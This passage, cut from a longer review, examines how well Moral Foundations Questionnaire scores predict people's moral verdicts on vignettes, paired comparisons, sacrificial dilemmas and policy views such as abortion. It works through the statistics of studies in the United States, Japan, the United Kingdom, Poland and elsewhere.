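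The matching score was again a significant predictor for every group of vignettes that had one, though not always the best predictor. R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.37, much as in the United States. For emotional harm, fairness scores had a larger coefficient than care scores. For authority violations (disobedience and disrespect), fairness and purity scores both had larger coefficients than authority scores. The fairness result for authority violations fits poorly with the theory, which places fairness among the individualizing foundations and authority among the binding ones.

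The profile explained 33 percent of the variance in ratings of fairness violations in Japan, almost twice the American figure. The mismatch between the two instruments therefore can't fully explain the weak American result, since the Japanese versions have largely the same content. Japanese fairness scores may partly measure a general readiness to condemn. In an analysis of which vignettes people rate alike, many care and liberty violations grouped with the fairness violations.

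The Brazilian and Dutch adaptations of the vignettes didn't include the MFQ, so they provide no direct evidence on whether questionnaire scores predict ratings, but they do show how people outside the United States rate the vignettes. Marques, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *Translation and validation of the Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFVs)*, gave 90 translated vignettes to 494 university students in São Paulo, and kept 68 after checking which ones grouped as intended. The students judged care, fairness and liberty violations more harshly than the American sample did, and purity violations less harshly (3.45 against 3.85 on the 1-to-5 scale). Some commented that the purity acts were strange but not wrong, because a person could do them in private without harming anyone. Marques and colleagues caution that the samples differed in more than nationality, and suspect that the students were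 more left-wing.

The choice of cases limits what a profile can explain, because a loyalty score could hardly predict differences in ratings of an act that almost everyone accepts. In the Dutch adaptation, 586 people each rated five of 120 vignettes. More than half of the raters saw nothing wrong with a former minister giving up Dutch citizenship or a Dutch swimmer cheering for a Chinese rival.

In both countries, more conservative or right-wing people judged loyalty, authority and purity violations more harshly, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.26. In the Netherlands, right-leaning people were also harsher about fairness violations (0.18) and the harmless control sentences (0.21). The correlation for the controls was as large as the one for authority violations, so at least some of the Dutch political difference probably reflects general harshness rather than a particular concern for authority.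 General harshness could also explain some of the link between foundation scores and ratings.

### From many vignettes to one verdict

All the R² values so far are for scores that combine seven or more ratings, and a profile predicts a single, noisier rating less well. How much less depends on k, the number of vignettes in the group, and on their alpha. If a group's score is a plain average and its vignettes are all equally good measures, the alpha formula implies that

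R² for one vignette = R² for the group / (k − (k − 1) × α).

中分 and colleagues report alpha for each group of vignettes. Alpha is 0.89 for the 16 loyalty vignettes, so the divisor is 16 − 15 × 0.89 = 2.65, and R² falls from 0.30 to 0.11. The last column of the table shows the result of the same calculation for every group.

| Vignettes (Japan) | Number | Matching coefficient | Largest other coefficient | R², group | R², one vignette (estimate) |
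|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care, emotional | 16 | 0.22 | 0.34 (fairness) | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Care, animals | 9 | 0.50 | 0.08 (fairness) | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Care, humans | 7 | 0.30 | 0.15 (fairness) | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Fairness | 17 | 0.41 | 0.16 (care) | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Liberty | 17 | none | 0.34 (fairness) | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Loyalty | 16 | 0.47 | 0.14 (purity) | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Authority | 17 | 0.16 | 0.24 (fairness) | 0.37 | 0.13 |
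| Purity | 17 | 0.31 | 0.16 (care) | 0.34 | 0.11 |

A person's profile thus explains about 10 percent of the variance in ratings of a typical single vignette (an R² of about 0.1). If we compare two random people's ratings of one vignette and ignore ties, we should be able to pick the harsher judge from their profiles about 60 percent of the time. A profile is much more useful for predicting how harshly someone judges disloyalty in general than for predicting how they judge the employee who jokes with competitors.

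### What the MFQ's structure does to prediction

Researchers use factor models to test whether the six items for a foundation measure one thing. They specify which concern underlies each item, then check whether the correlations this implies match those in the data. A common index of fit, the CFI, equals 1 for a perfect match, and the usual minimum for a good fit is 0.95.

The five-foundation model fits people's answers to the full Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) poorly. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) lists earlier results in which the model's comparative fit index (CFI, where 1 is a perfect fit) ranges from 0.68 among Swedish students to 0.88 in an Eastern European online sample. The model usually fits better than models with fewer factors, so the five foundations are a reasonable starting point, but they leave much of the correlation among people's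 answers unexplained.

Zakharin and Bates built a better-fitting model from the answers of 2,039 people in the United Kingdom and replicated it in four other datasets, including samples from the United States, Australia and China. Their model keeps care and fairness unchanged but splits loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and separates purity from sanctity. It also allows for a general tendency to give high answers.

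If loyalty to clan and loyalty to country are separate, averaging them into one score discards information that could help predict verdicts. Suppose one woman loves her country but feels little obligation to relatives, and another has the opposite priorities. Both could get the same middling loyalty score. The first would probably be harsher on the ambassador who jokes abroad about stupid Americans, and the second on a man who leaves the family business for its main competitor. Separate scores for clan and country might predict both verdicts better, but each would be noisier because it would rest on fewer items.

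The two question formats cause a different problem. Models that separate relevance items from judgment items treat person i's answer to item k roughly as

answer_ik = λ_k × F_i + μ_k × M_i + error_ik,

where F is how much the person cares about the foundation, M is how they tend to answer items in that format, and λ and μ are the strengths of the two influences. An ordinary MFQ score mixes F with the answering tendencies for both formats. If the tendencies carry over to the vignettes, they make the questionnaire seem to predict moral verdicts when it partly predicts how people use rating scales. If they don't carry over, they act as noise and make the link look too weak.

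Wormley and colleagues found that separating the formats changed how strongly foundation scores correlated with various attitudes, thinking styles and moral decisions. They recommend modelling the difference between formats and keeping the relevance items, which other researchers had proposed dropping. Despite the poor fit, the R² values from the United States and Japan still describe how well ordinary scores predict ratings. But the individual coefficients are harder to interpret, because a large coefficient for loyalty may partly reflect an answering habit, or may reflect only one kind of loyalty.

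### Whether the MFQ-2 predicts better

The MFQ-2 avoids the problem of mixed question formats by using only one. Atari and colleagues compared its predictions with the MFQ's in a study of 1,410 people from three populations. Across 30 outcome scores, the MFQ-2 explained an average of 37 percent of the variance, and the MFQ explained 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 3 to 12 percentage points.

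The 30 outcomes included empathy, disgust sensitivity, authoritarianism, religiosity and political orientation, but no judgments of specific cases. They were mostly measured with questionnaires that, like the MFQ-2, ask people about themselves or their general opinions. Some, such as support for redistribution and a preference for rewarding merit, also overlapped in content with the new equality and proportionality items. The MFQ-2's advantage over the MFQ might therefore be smaller for vignettes.

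The American and Japanese regressions might give different results with the MFQ-2. Purity scores on the MFQ and MFQ-2 correlate at 0.76, but care scores correlate at only 0.57. MFQ fairness correlates at 0.33 with MFQ-2 equality and 0.20 with MFQ-2 proportionality, so neither is a close substitute for it.

The new proportionality score should suit the existing fairness vignettes, but none of them obviously matches the equality score. The researchers who adapted the vignettes for the Netherlands have called for new ones that cover equality and proportionality separately.

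## What people choose when two wrongs are compared

Some people judge everything harshly, which can make foundation scores seem to predict ratings better than they do. Asking people which of two wrongs is worse avoids this problem. Suppose person i adds the same amount, h_i, to every rating. In the weighted-sum model, the difference between their ratings of cases j and k is

rating_ij − rating_ik = (b_j − b_k) + Σ_f w_if × (e_jf − e_kf) + noise,

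and h_i has dropped out. What remains is how bad people in general find each case, and how much weight this person gives to the foundations that one case engages more than the other.

Comparisons also force people to set priorities, which the MFQ doesn't. They have to decide, for example, whether a trainer who jabs a dolphin is worse than an ambassador who mocks Americans. But their choice doesn't show how wrong they think either act is. Someone who finds both acts trivial may make the same choice as someone who finds both outrageous.

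### The paired-comparison study

Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, used this method to compare people with different politics. In February 2022 the polling company YouGov surveyed samples chosen to represent the United Kingdom (1,598 people) and the United States (2,375 people), showing each person six pairs of vignettes. The pairs came from 74 lightly edited vignettes by Clifford and colleagues: 26 on care, 14 on authority, 13 on loyalty, 12 on fairness and 9 on purity. One pair compared a man who lies about how many days he has taken off work with a man who punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain. Respondents picked the act that was "more wrong" or said the two were about the same.

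In April 2023, another 2,321 Americans compared pairs of MFQ items. Half chose the consideration more relevant to their moral thinking, and half chose the statement they agreed with more. Because both experiments used comparisons, differences between their results should come from the items rather than the form of the question.

No participant both completed the MFQ and compared vignettes, so the study uses political ideology in place of a foundation profile. The study can directly test whether liberals and conservatives judge cases differently, but it gives only indirect evidence about whether a person's own profile predicts their choices. Ideology is a weak substitute because, in Clifford and colleagues' sample, it predicted ratings much less well than profiles did.

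### The Bradley–Terry model

Blumenau and Lauderdale analyzed the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of many paired contests into a ranking, much as chess ratings do. Each vignette j has a severity, α_j. Leaving aside "about the same" answers, the probability that someone picks j over k is

P(j over k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α_j − α_k)).

When two vignettes are equally severe, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A vignette that is one point more severe than the other is chosen 73 percent of the time, and one that is two points more severe is chosen 88 percent of the time.

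To allow for "about the same" answers, the model adds cutoffs that the difference in severity has to overcome. With d for that difference and the same cutoff c on both sides,

P(j worse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − c)) and P(k worse) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + c)),

and the remaining probability goes to "about the same".

The model is hierarchical because the severities have a model of their own. For a respondent in ideological group p,

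α_jp = μ_f + γ_fp + ν_j,

where μ_f is the average severity of violations of foundation f, γ_fp is how far group p departs from moderates on that foundation, and ν_j is how much worse or milder this vignette is than others of its kind. Each vignette appeared in only about 256 British and 380 American comparisons, so the model pulls uncertain estimates toward the average for the foundation. It also assumes that neighboring groups on the seven-point ideology scale have similar values of γ.

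In this invented example, care violations have an average severity of 0.1 and loyalty violations −1.0. The man who leaves his dog in the rain is a typical care violation (ν = 0), and the employee who jokes with competitors is a fairly bad loyalty violation (ν = 0.3). For strong liberals, γ is 0.2 for care and −0.3 for loyalty, and for strong conservatives the signs are reversed. The cutoff c is 0.6.

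| Respondent | Severity, dog | Severity, employee | Dog worse | About the same | Employee worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong liberal | 0.3 | −1.0 | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | −0.7 | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Strong conservative | −0.1 | −0.4 | 43% | 29% | 29% |

The liberals and conservatives in this example differ widely, in the direction moral foundations theory predicts. Both groups are still more likely to choose the dog's owner than the employee, because the average difference between the two cases outweighs the difference between the groups.

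### Which foundations people treat as important

In both countries, respondents judged care, fairness and purity violations worse on average than loyalty and authority violations. But when Americans compared MFQ items, they put care and fairness ahead of all three binding foundations, including purity.

People may not realize how much they care about purity until they read about a concrete violation. Or the disgusting acts in the purity vignettes may be more extreme than the other wrongs. Blumenau and Lauderdale acknowledge that nobody can draw a representative sample of purity violations, because nobody can define the full set. The study therefore can't establish which foundation matters most in general.

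The foundation a vignette violates is also a fairly weak predictor of how bad the vignette seems, accounting for 38 percent of the variance in severity across vignettes in the UK and 31 percent in the US. These figures describe differences between cases, so they aren't comparable with the R² values for differences between people. Two wrongs of the same kind can differ greatly in severity, so knowing that someone puts care above loyalty is not enough to predict their choice between a mild cruelty and a serious betrayal.

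### How much liberals and conservatives differ

As expected, people further to the right gave less weight to care violations and more to loyalty and authority violations, with the clearest differences at the extremes. The weight given to purity was unrelated to ideology, and the only sign of a relationship for fairness was that the most liberal Americans gave it somewhat more weight. In the MFQ comparisons, all five foundations showed steep differences by ideology, much as Graham and colleagues had found with ratings. The relationship with ideology was about equally strong in both experiments only for loyalty.

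The purity result conflicts with Clifford and colleagues' finding that conservatives rated purity violations more harshly. Blumenau and Lauderdale attribute such discrepancies mainly to the earlier study's younger, unrepresentative sample and its use of ratings. Comparisons also measure how wrongs rank against each other, not how harshly each is judged. A conservative who judged every kind of wrong more harshly than a liberal did could still make the same choices, so the new result means only that the left and the right rank purity about equally high relative to other concerns.

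To measure how much ideological groups agree overall, Blumenau and Lauderdale fitted another version of the model that estimates each vignette's severity separately for each group, along with the correlations between the groups' severities. The table shows these correlations, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Groups compared | Vignettes, UK | Vignettes, US | MFQ items, US |
|---|---|---|---|
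| Left and right | 0.94 (0.89 to 0.97) | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.95) | 0.37 (−0.02 to 0.68) |
| Strongly left and strongly right | 0.63 (0.26 to 0.89) | 0.82 (0.69 to 0.91) | 0.05 (−0.43 to 0.54) |

The correlation was 0.95 between Trump and Biden voters, and 0.98 between people who voted to leave the European Union and people who voted to remain. The lowest correlation for vignettes, 0.63, is very uncertain because only 4.5 percent of British respondents called themselves strongly left or strongly right.

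The contrast between vignettes and MFQ items partly reflects how much the items vary. Suppose each side's severity for an item is a shared component plus an independent departure of its own. The correlation between the two sides is then

shared variance / (shared variance + variance of the departures).

If the departures have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation is 0.90 when the shared component has a standard deviation of 0.9, but only 0.41 when it has one of 0.25. The vignettes vary far more in severity than the MFQ items vary in importance. In a working version of the paper, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023) also report that people gave the middle answer in 45 percent of MFQ comparisons, against 32 percent of American vignette comparisons. A low correlation for the MFQ therefore doesn't by itself mean that the two sides disagree more about principles than about cases. The steeper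 relationship between ideology and the choice of MFQ items is better evidence that they do.

In *Competing moral minds*, Johnston, Ciuk and Lopez (2025) reached a similar conclusion with other methods. Across six tests with American adults, they found smaller moral differences between left and right than the MFQ shows. Blumenau and Lauderdale suspect that people who are asked about their principles emphasize the ones that support their politics. If so, some of the variation in MFQ scores reflects how people justify their views, and that variation may not help much in predicting verdicts on everyday wrongs.

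### The Moral Foundations Conflict Task

Testing whether a person's profile predicts their choices requires measuring both in the same people. Ahluwalia‐McMeddes, Moore and colleagues (2024) did so in four studies, reported in *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*. In their Moral Foundations Conflict Task, people choose quickly between two words or phrases from different foundations. For example, they might decide whether it is worse to "cheat to get ahead" or to "do something disgusting", or whether it is better to be compassionate or pious.

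Each person makes 160 choices, 16 for each of the ten possible pairs of foundations. Their score for a foundation is the share of its 64 appearances in which they chose it. The five scores add up to 2.5, apart from rounding and excluded answers, so nobody can score high on all of them. Because the phrases are much closer to MFQ items than to vignettes, the task tests how people trade off principles rather than how they judge cases.

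In the first study, of 75 British students, MFQ scores correlated with the matching task scores at 0.47 for care, 0.55 for loyalty and 0.53 for purity. The correlations for authority (0.30) and fairness (0.20) were not statistically significant. In the last study, of 700 British adults, the five correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.59. People who scored high on a foundation chose it more often than others did, but an MFQ score explained only 10 to 35 percent of the variance in the matching task score.

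The team also checked whether the two measures put each person's foundations in the same order. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both measures order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. The average τ ranged from 0.47 to 0.61 across the four studies. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.50 means the measures agree on 75 percent of pairs. But much of this agreement could come from priorities that most people share. In the last study, the average MFQ scores and the average task scores ordered nine of the ten pairs of foundations the same way, which gives a τ of 0.80 without any information about individuals.

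The two middle studies tested whether people choose intuitively. If people did the task by reasoning about their principles, distraction or alcohol should have weakened the link between their choices and their MFQ scores. In one study, 49 of 99 students counted high-pitched tones while choosing. In the other, 46 of 89 people first drank enough to reach an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.03 percent. Neither changed the link detectably. The data were about four times as likely if distraction had no effect as if it had one. For alcohol, the ratio was between two and three. This is modest evidence, especially since many students counted the tones badly and the team didn't measure blood alcohol. *Moral foundations conflict task*, Ahluwalia's thesis introducing the task, reports that encouraging people to deliberate didn't seem to change the link either. The task may therefore measure fairly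 stable preferences that people express whether they think quickly or slowly.

### Choices and response times

Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and colleagues used the first study's response times to fit a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. The evidence starts midway between two boundaries, one for each option, and the person chooses when it reaches either boundary. The drift rate v is the average speed at which evidence builds up in favor of one option. The distance between the boundaries, a, represents caution, and a separate term covers the time people need to read and press a key. With the noise set to a standard size,

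P(choosing the favored option) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × v)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a × v in place of the difference in severity. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, the drift-diffusion model predicts how long a choice takes. With a = 2.5, for example, doubling the drift rate from 0.24 to 0.48 raises the probability from 65 to 77 percent and shortens the average decision from 1.52 to 1.40 seconds.

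The team ranked each student's foundations by MFQ score and treated a choice as correct if it favored the higher-ranked foundation. Drift rates were higher when the two foundations were further apart in rank. They also tended to be higher when both foundations ranked near the top, so students decided faster between their first and second foundations than between their second and third. Simulations from the fitted model closely reproduced the choices and response times.

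Ahluwalia-McMeddes and colleagues take this pattern as support for several distinct moral foundations. But most theories in which people care about some things more than others would also predict slower choices between options they value equally. The drift rates also depended on each foundation's rank rather than on which foundation it was. The response times show that the MFQ ranking is related to how people decide, but not that each foundation is a separate psychological mechanism.

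The students' choices followed their own MFQ rankings 64 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. A better benchmark is to predict the same priorities for every student. On average, the students chose care in 70 percent of its appearances, fairness in 57, loyalty in 46, purity in 39 and authority in 37. If the gaps between these figures carry over proportionally to each pair, predicting this order for everyone would be right about 63 percent of the time. That estimate is rough, and slightly inflated because the order comes from the same choices it predicts. Still, it suggests that a student's own MFQ ranking predicted choices little better than the group's average order, although combining the two would probably work better than either.

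### Links with political orientation

The team's last study also measured political orientation, right-wing authoritarianism (support for authority and tradition) and social dominance orientation (a preference for hierarchy between groups). The table compares how closely the MFQ and the Conflict Task relate to these measures. The last two columns show how much of the variance in each foundation score the political measures explain.

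| Foundation | Correlation with conservatism, MFQ | Correlation with conservatism, task | R², MFQ | R², task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Fairness | −0.30 | −0.47 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Loyalty | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Authority | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Purity | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

The political measures explain more of the variance in the MFQ score than in the task score for every foundation except fairness, so the table doesn't support the conclusion by Ahluwalia-McMeddes and colleagues that the task outperforms the MFQ. They also conclude that the task explains variance in political orientation that the MFQ misses.

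The team relied on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of model fit where lower is better. The AIC was 6,022 for the task model and 11,225 for the MFQ model. But the two models predict different scores on different scales, and the AIC depends on the scale. With 700 people and five scores, multiplying every score by five makes the predictions no worse but raises the AIC by 2 × 700 × 5 × ln 5, or about 11,300, which is more than twice the reported gap.

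The team did not report testing whether adding the task scores to MFQ scores improved the prediction of political orientation, which they would have needed to do to show unique variance. The task may well improve the prediction, especially for fairness, where its correlation with conservatism is clearly stronger than the MFQ's.

The study does show that political differences persist when people have to choose quickly between short phrases. The MFQ comparisons also showed steep differences. Together, these results suggest that liberals and conservatives agreed so closely about the vignettes because the vignettes describe concrete acts, not because respondents had to choose.

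### Shared rankings and individual differences

Groups can agree closely even when profiles predict how individuals differ. In the earlier example, Ben's higher loyalty score should make him rate the joking employee 0.5 points more harshly than Anna does. If the same gap held across 30 loyalty cases whose average ratings ranged from mild to severe, Ben's and Anna's ratings would correlate perfectly, apart from noise, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. The loyalty score would still predict that Ben judges more harshly.

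When a loyalty case is compared with a care case, Ben's extra half point can change his choice only if the two cases already seem about equally wrong. He and Anna will agree that torturing an animal is worse than cheering for a rival team, so their profiles don't help predict that verdict. Profiles are most useful for pairs that divide people fairly evenly. The paired-comparison study averages over randomly chosen pairs, which gives a fair picture of overall agreement but can hide larger differences on close pairs.

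Group averages also hide disagreement within groups. Two liberals can have very different loyalty scores, and neither the correlation of 0.91 nor the weak effects of ideology show how differently they would choose. Each person made only six choices, which is too few to estimate individual priorities reliably.

### Whether apolitical vignettes understate group differences

Clifford and colleagues kept political content, particular social groups and violations of sacred objects out of their vignettes, which may have removed many of the cases that divide liberals and conservatives. In Voelkel and Brandt's experiment, naming a liberal or conservative in a vignette was enough to change how ideology related to the ratings.

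Blumenau and Lauderdale regard the apolitical content as an advantage. They argue that if they had asked about abortion, respondents might have repeated their political side's position, and the answers would not have shown whether differing moral intuitions caused the split. That is a good reason to use apolitical cases when studying the origins of political disagreement. The cause matters less for predicting verdicts, because someone who wants to know what a conservative will say about abortion only needs the prediction to be right.

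In *Polarization over the Priority of Political Problems*, the same researchers (Lauderdale and Blumenau, 2023) later asked people in the UK and US to compare pairs drawn from 41 political problems. Some respondents chose which problem was worse in an individual instance, some chose which was worse for their country, and others chose which was the higher priority for government. In both countries, left and right ranked the individual instances very similarly. The British left and right also largely agreed on the other two questions, but the rankings of the American left and right were only weakly correlated.

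Lauderdale and Blumenau suggest that Americans disagree mainly about how common different problems are. One murder is worse than one person's experience of inflation, but inflation can be the bigger national problem because it affects everyone. Two people who agree about single instances can therefore disagree about national priorities if they have different beliefs about how common each problem is, and a foundation profile doesn't measure those beliefs.

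This finding makes it less likely that liberals and conservatives agreed about the vignettes only because the vignettes were apolitical. But judging which problem is worse differs from judging which person acted more wrongly, and both differ from voting on a policy, where the two sides often divide. A set of mostly apolitical wrongs therefore cannot establish Blumenau and Lauderdale's broader conclusion that differences in moral intuition are too small to explain political polarization.

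## Sacrificial dilemmas, policy disputes and everyday conduct

People on the left and right rank the wrongs in the vignettes similarly, but people disagree far more about whether to kill one person to save five or whether to allow abortion. Conduct should be harder to predict than opinions, because people don't always act on their beliefs.

### Killing one person to save several

In a well-known sacrificial dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a footbridge into its path. A high care score doesn't clearly predict either judgment, because someone who cares a great deal about harm may be appalled by the push or by the five deaths. In the weighted-sum model, the act's engagement with care is the difference between these two large harms, so even its sign is uncertain without data.

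In 2015, the psychologists Damien Crone and Simon Laham compared 307 people's moral-foundations scores with their judgments of whether it was acceptable to cause fatal harm to one person to save several others. People with higher care or purity scores were less willing to accept the sacrifice, while people with higher loyalty scores were more willing. Care and purity explained similar amounts of unique variance, meaning variance that the other scores didn't explain. Perhaps people who value loyalty expect individuals to give things up for the group, but a one-time survey can't confirm that.

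Crone and Laham reasoned that if morality comes down to harm, as the harm-based theory holds, concern about harm should clearly be the best predictor of moral judgments, especially when lives are at stake. They found that it was not clearly the best predictor. A standard care score even has an advantage here, because one of the MFQ's six care items is the statement that killing a human being can never be right, which is nearly the question people answer in the dilemma.

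But the harm-based theory is about how much harm someone sees in a particular act, which a care score doesn't measure. The result is a good reason not to predict dilemma verdicts from care scores alone, but it is weaker evidence against the theory. To test the theory directly, researchers would have to ask each person how much harm they see in the push.

People can also accept the same sacrifice for different reasons. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* cites several studies that link acceptance to psychopathy and to reduced concern about harming others, so some people who would push the stranger may simply mind killing less. To separate this from a wish to save lives, researchers use a method called process dissociation. They add dilemmas in which the harm does no good overall, and calculate

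U = c − s and D = s / (1 − U),

where c is the share of pointless harms a person rejects and s is the share of life-saving harms they reject. U represents the tendency to choose the best outcome, and D the tendency to reject harm regardless of outcome. Suppose two people each reject half of the life-saving harms. One rejects 95 percent of the pointless harms, which gives a U of 0.45 and a D of 0.91. The other rejects only 60 percent of them, for a U of 0.10 and a D of 0.56. They would look identical in an ordinary dilemma study, although the second person cares much less about both harm and outcomes.

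Conway and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, used this method in four studies with 1,116 participants. When the person to be sacrificed was guilty rather than innocent, participants' harm-rejection scores fell, while their outcome scores did not change. Fairness therefore matters in these dilemmas, at least when the story raises who deserves to die. A general belief that the world is just predicted lower outcome scores and somewhat lower harm-rejection scores, but both links disappeared once the team accounted for the belief's overlap with psychopathy. The victim's guilt or innocence predicted people's answers more reliably than this general belief did.

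### Positions on disputed policies

The largest test on policy is *Tracing the threads* (Koleva, Graham and colleagues, 2012), which examined whether moral concerns connect the seemingly unrelated or even contradictory positions on each side of the American "culture war". Across two studies, the team compared the foundation scores of 24,739 participants with their positions on 20 issues, such as abortion. The scores predicted positions even after the team accounted for ideology, age, gender, religious attendance and interest in politics. Purity was an especially strong predictor. For abortion, it was the only one of the five scores that predicted people's views once the other variables were in the model.

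In *Morality and politics*, Miles and Vaisey (2015) report that moral scores typically explained more variance in political attitudes than age, gender, religious attendance or political interest did, a list that does not include ideology. Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of an effect in samples this large. With 10,000 people, a score that adds only 0.04 percentage points of explained variance can be statistically significant.

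Miles and Vaisey's results give a rough idea of how closely morality and politics are related among Americans in general. They used a nationally representative survey of 1,508 adults and 19 moral measures from four research traditions, including the five foundation scores. Together, the measures explained 33 percent of the variance in left–right orientation, which combined self-rated ideology and party affiliation. Demographic and religious variables explained 21 percent. When they left out self-described strong Democrats and strong Republicans, the moral measures still explained 24 percent. The five foundation scores alone can't have explained more than all 19 measures did. One weakness is that the survey did not include the MFQ, so Miles and Vaisey estimated respondents' answers to its 20-item short form from another survey.

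### The Polish abortion study

*Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* looks at abortion in detail, whereas *Tracing the threads* covers many issues. The researchers surveyed 479 Polish women in 2021, soon after a court ruling banned abortion in cases of severe damage to the fetus. Of these, 332 called themselves pro-choice and 147 pro-life. The table shows how well several measures separate the two groups. The last column estimates how often a measure would correctly identify the pro-life woman in a pair with one woman from each group. This estimate assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true.

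| Measure (scale) | Pro-choice mean | Pro-life mean | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious practice (1–8) | 2.48 | 5.67 | 87% |
| Liberal views on social issues (0–7) | 5.64 | 3.73 | 80% |
| MFQ purity (1–6) | 3.12 | 4.17 | 76% |
| MFQ authority (1–6) | 2.84 | 3.42 | 67% |
| MFQ loyalty (1–6) | 3.15 | 3.57 | 64% |
| MFQ care (1–6) | 5.24 | 5.30 | 53% |
| Liberty vignettes (1–5) | 4.34 | 4.00 | 62% |
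| Purity vignettes (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.96 | 52% |

The purity score predicts well, but a single question about religious practice predicts better. Once the researchers controlled for religious practice and for economic and social views, none of the five MFQ scores differed between the two groups. But Koleva and colleagues found that purity predicted abortion views even after controlling for ideology and church attendance. The two results are compatible if purity's own contribution is small, because a study of 479 women would often miss a contribution of 1 percent.

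Even after the adjustment, the groups differed slightly on six of the seven sets of vignettes. The researchers report that pro-choice women judged care and liberty violations more harshly, and that pro-life women judged fairness, authority and purity violations more harshly. The reported direction for fairness, authority and purity is probably wrong. Pro-choice women rated fairness violations slightly more harshly before the adjustment, and religion and politics were too weakly related to those ratings to reverse the gap. The statistics for authority and purity also fit better if pro-choice women were the harsher group. If so, pro-choice women judged nearly every kind of wrong a little more harshly than pro-life women with similar religion and politics, which looks more like general harshness than a distinctive set of moral concerns.

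### Questionnaire items that resemble the policies

The MFQ may predict policy views partly because some of its items measure similar opinions. Respondents rate their agreement that chastity is an important virtue (a purity item) and that men and women have different roles to play in society (an authority item). A person who agrees with both will probably hold conservative views on sex education or women in combat.

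A single overlapping item can make a large difference. Suppose a policy view correlates at 0.6 with the chastity item and at 0.2 with each of the other five purity items, and the items correlate with each other at 0.51, the average implied by Atari and colleagues' data. The correlation between the policy view and the purity score is then

(0.6 + 5 × 0.2) / √(6 + 30 × 0.51) = 0.35,

for an R² of 0.12. Without the chastity item, the correlation is 0.26 and R² is 0.07. In this invented example, one item out of six supplies almost half of the explained variance.

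Miles and Vaisey thought this problem minor because the MFQ always averages its political items with nonpolitical ones, and because the measures with political content were never the strongest predictors. But they were predicting general left–right orientation, and overlap should matter more when the outcome is a specific policy that an item resembles.

They also tested individual items while holding the other moral measures constant. Purity's link to conservatism came almost entirely from the item about calling some acts wrong because they are "unnatural". Neither of the two items about disgusting acts was a significant predictor. People often use the word "unnatural" to condemn homosexuality, so agreement may partly reflect a view on gay rights. Care's link to liberalism came mainly from the item that killing a human being can never be right. That item could also support a conservative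 position on abortion, so its political meaning depends heavily on the kind of killing a respondent has in mind.

These results give some support to Gray and colleagues, who would not use purity to explain political differences at all. If only one purity item predicts conservatism, it is misleading to say that people who value purity are more conservative.

Measures that don't mention sex, gender or religion avoid most of the circularity. Inbar, Pizarro and Bloom used a scale of disgust sensitivity and found that Americans who were more easily disgusted were more conservative on a range of issues. The link was strongest for abortion and gay marriage, a pattern that item overlap can't easily explain. The pattern is also hard to reconcile with Miles and Vaisey's analysis, in which disgust items were weak predictors, although the outcomes differed and Miles and Vaisey controlled for many other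 moral measures.

### Whether ideology comes first

Even a questionnaire with no political content could predict policy views without measuring what causes them. According to moral foundations theory, moral intuitions draw people toward a political side. But people could also pick up their political views from family and friends and then endorse the principles that justify those views.

*Ideology Justifies Morality* (Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith, 2019) looked for evidence on whether political attitudes shape moral foundations or the reverse, using three panel datasets from two countries. A panel study measures the same people repeatedly, so researchers can check whether earlier political attitudes predict later foundation scores, and vice versa. Political attitudes were stable over time, and there was some evidence that they predicted foundation scores better than the reverse. Penn State's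 *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals* describes politics as two or three times better at predicting morals. *Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition* cites these results in support of the view that people's moral principles rationalize their ideology.

The paper followed a study of Australian twins by some of the same researchers, who had found that foundation scores were less stable than political attitudes and showed little sign of genetic influence. In *Are moral foundations heritable?*, Haidt objected that the first wave of the twin study had measured each foundation with just two items but ideology with 23. Using data from 28,596 people, he found that the two-item scales had an average alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.74 for the full six-item scales, and an average absolute correlation with ideology of 0.29, compared with 0.45.

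Unequal noise can make politics look like the cause when it isn't. Suppose people's morals and politics are correlated at 0.6, never change, and have no effect on each other. A researcher measures both twice, then predicts each later measure from both earlier ones. Because the earlier moral score is noisy, the political measure supplies some of the information about morals that the score misses. The same happens in the other direction, but less so if the political measure is more precise. In this setup,

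(politics' apparent effect on later morals) / (morals' apparent effect on later politics) = (1 − R_M) / (1 − R_P),

where R_M and R_P are the reliabilities of the moral and political measures. With reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.90, the standardized coefficients are 0.24 and 0.05, so politics seems almost five times as influential. The full MFQ's 0.74 still produces a ratio of 2.6.

A ratio of two or three is therefore weak evidence of causation by itself, and Hatemi told Penn State that prediction doesn't prove causation. But Haidt's 2016 objection was to the twin study, and it doesn't refute the later paper. Hatemi and colleagues examined whether measurement problems could explain the twin results and found no support for that explanation.

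Haidt's other reply is that ideology is a lasting social identity, so someone might become more compassionate after traveling in a poor country but stay with the same party. Their foundation scores could therefore shift while their politics stayed the same, even if moral intuitions had helped form those politics years earlier.

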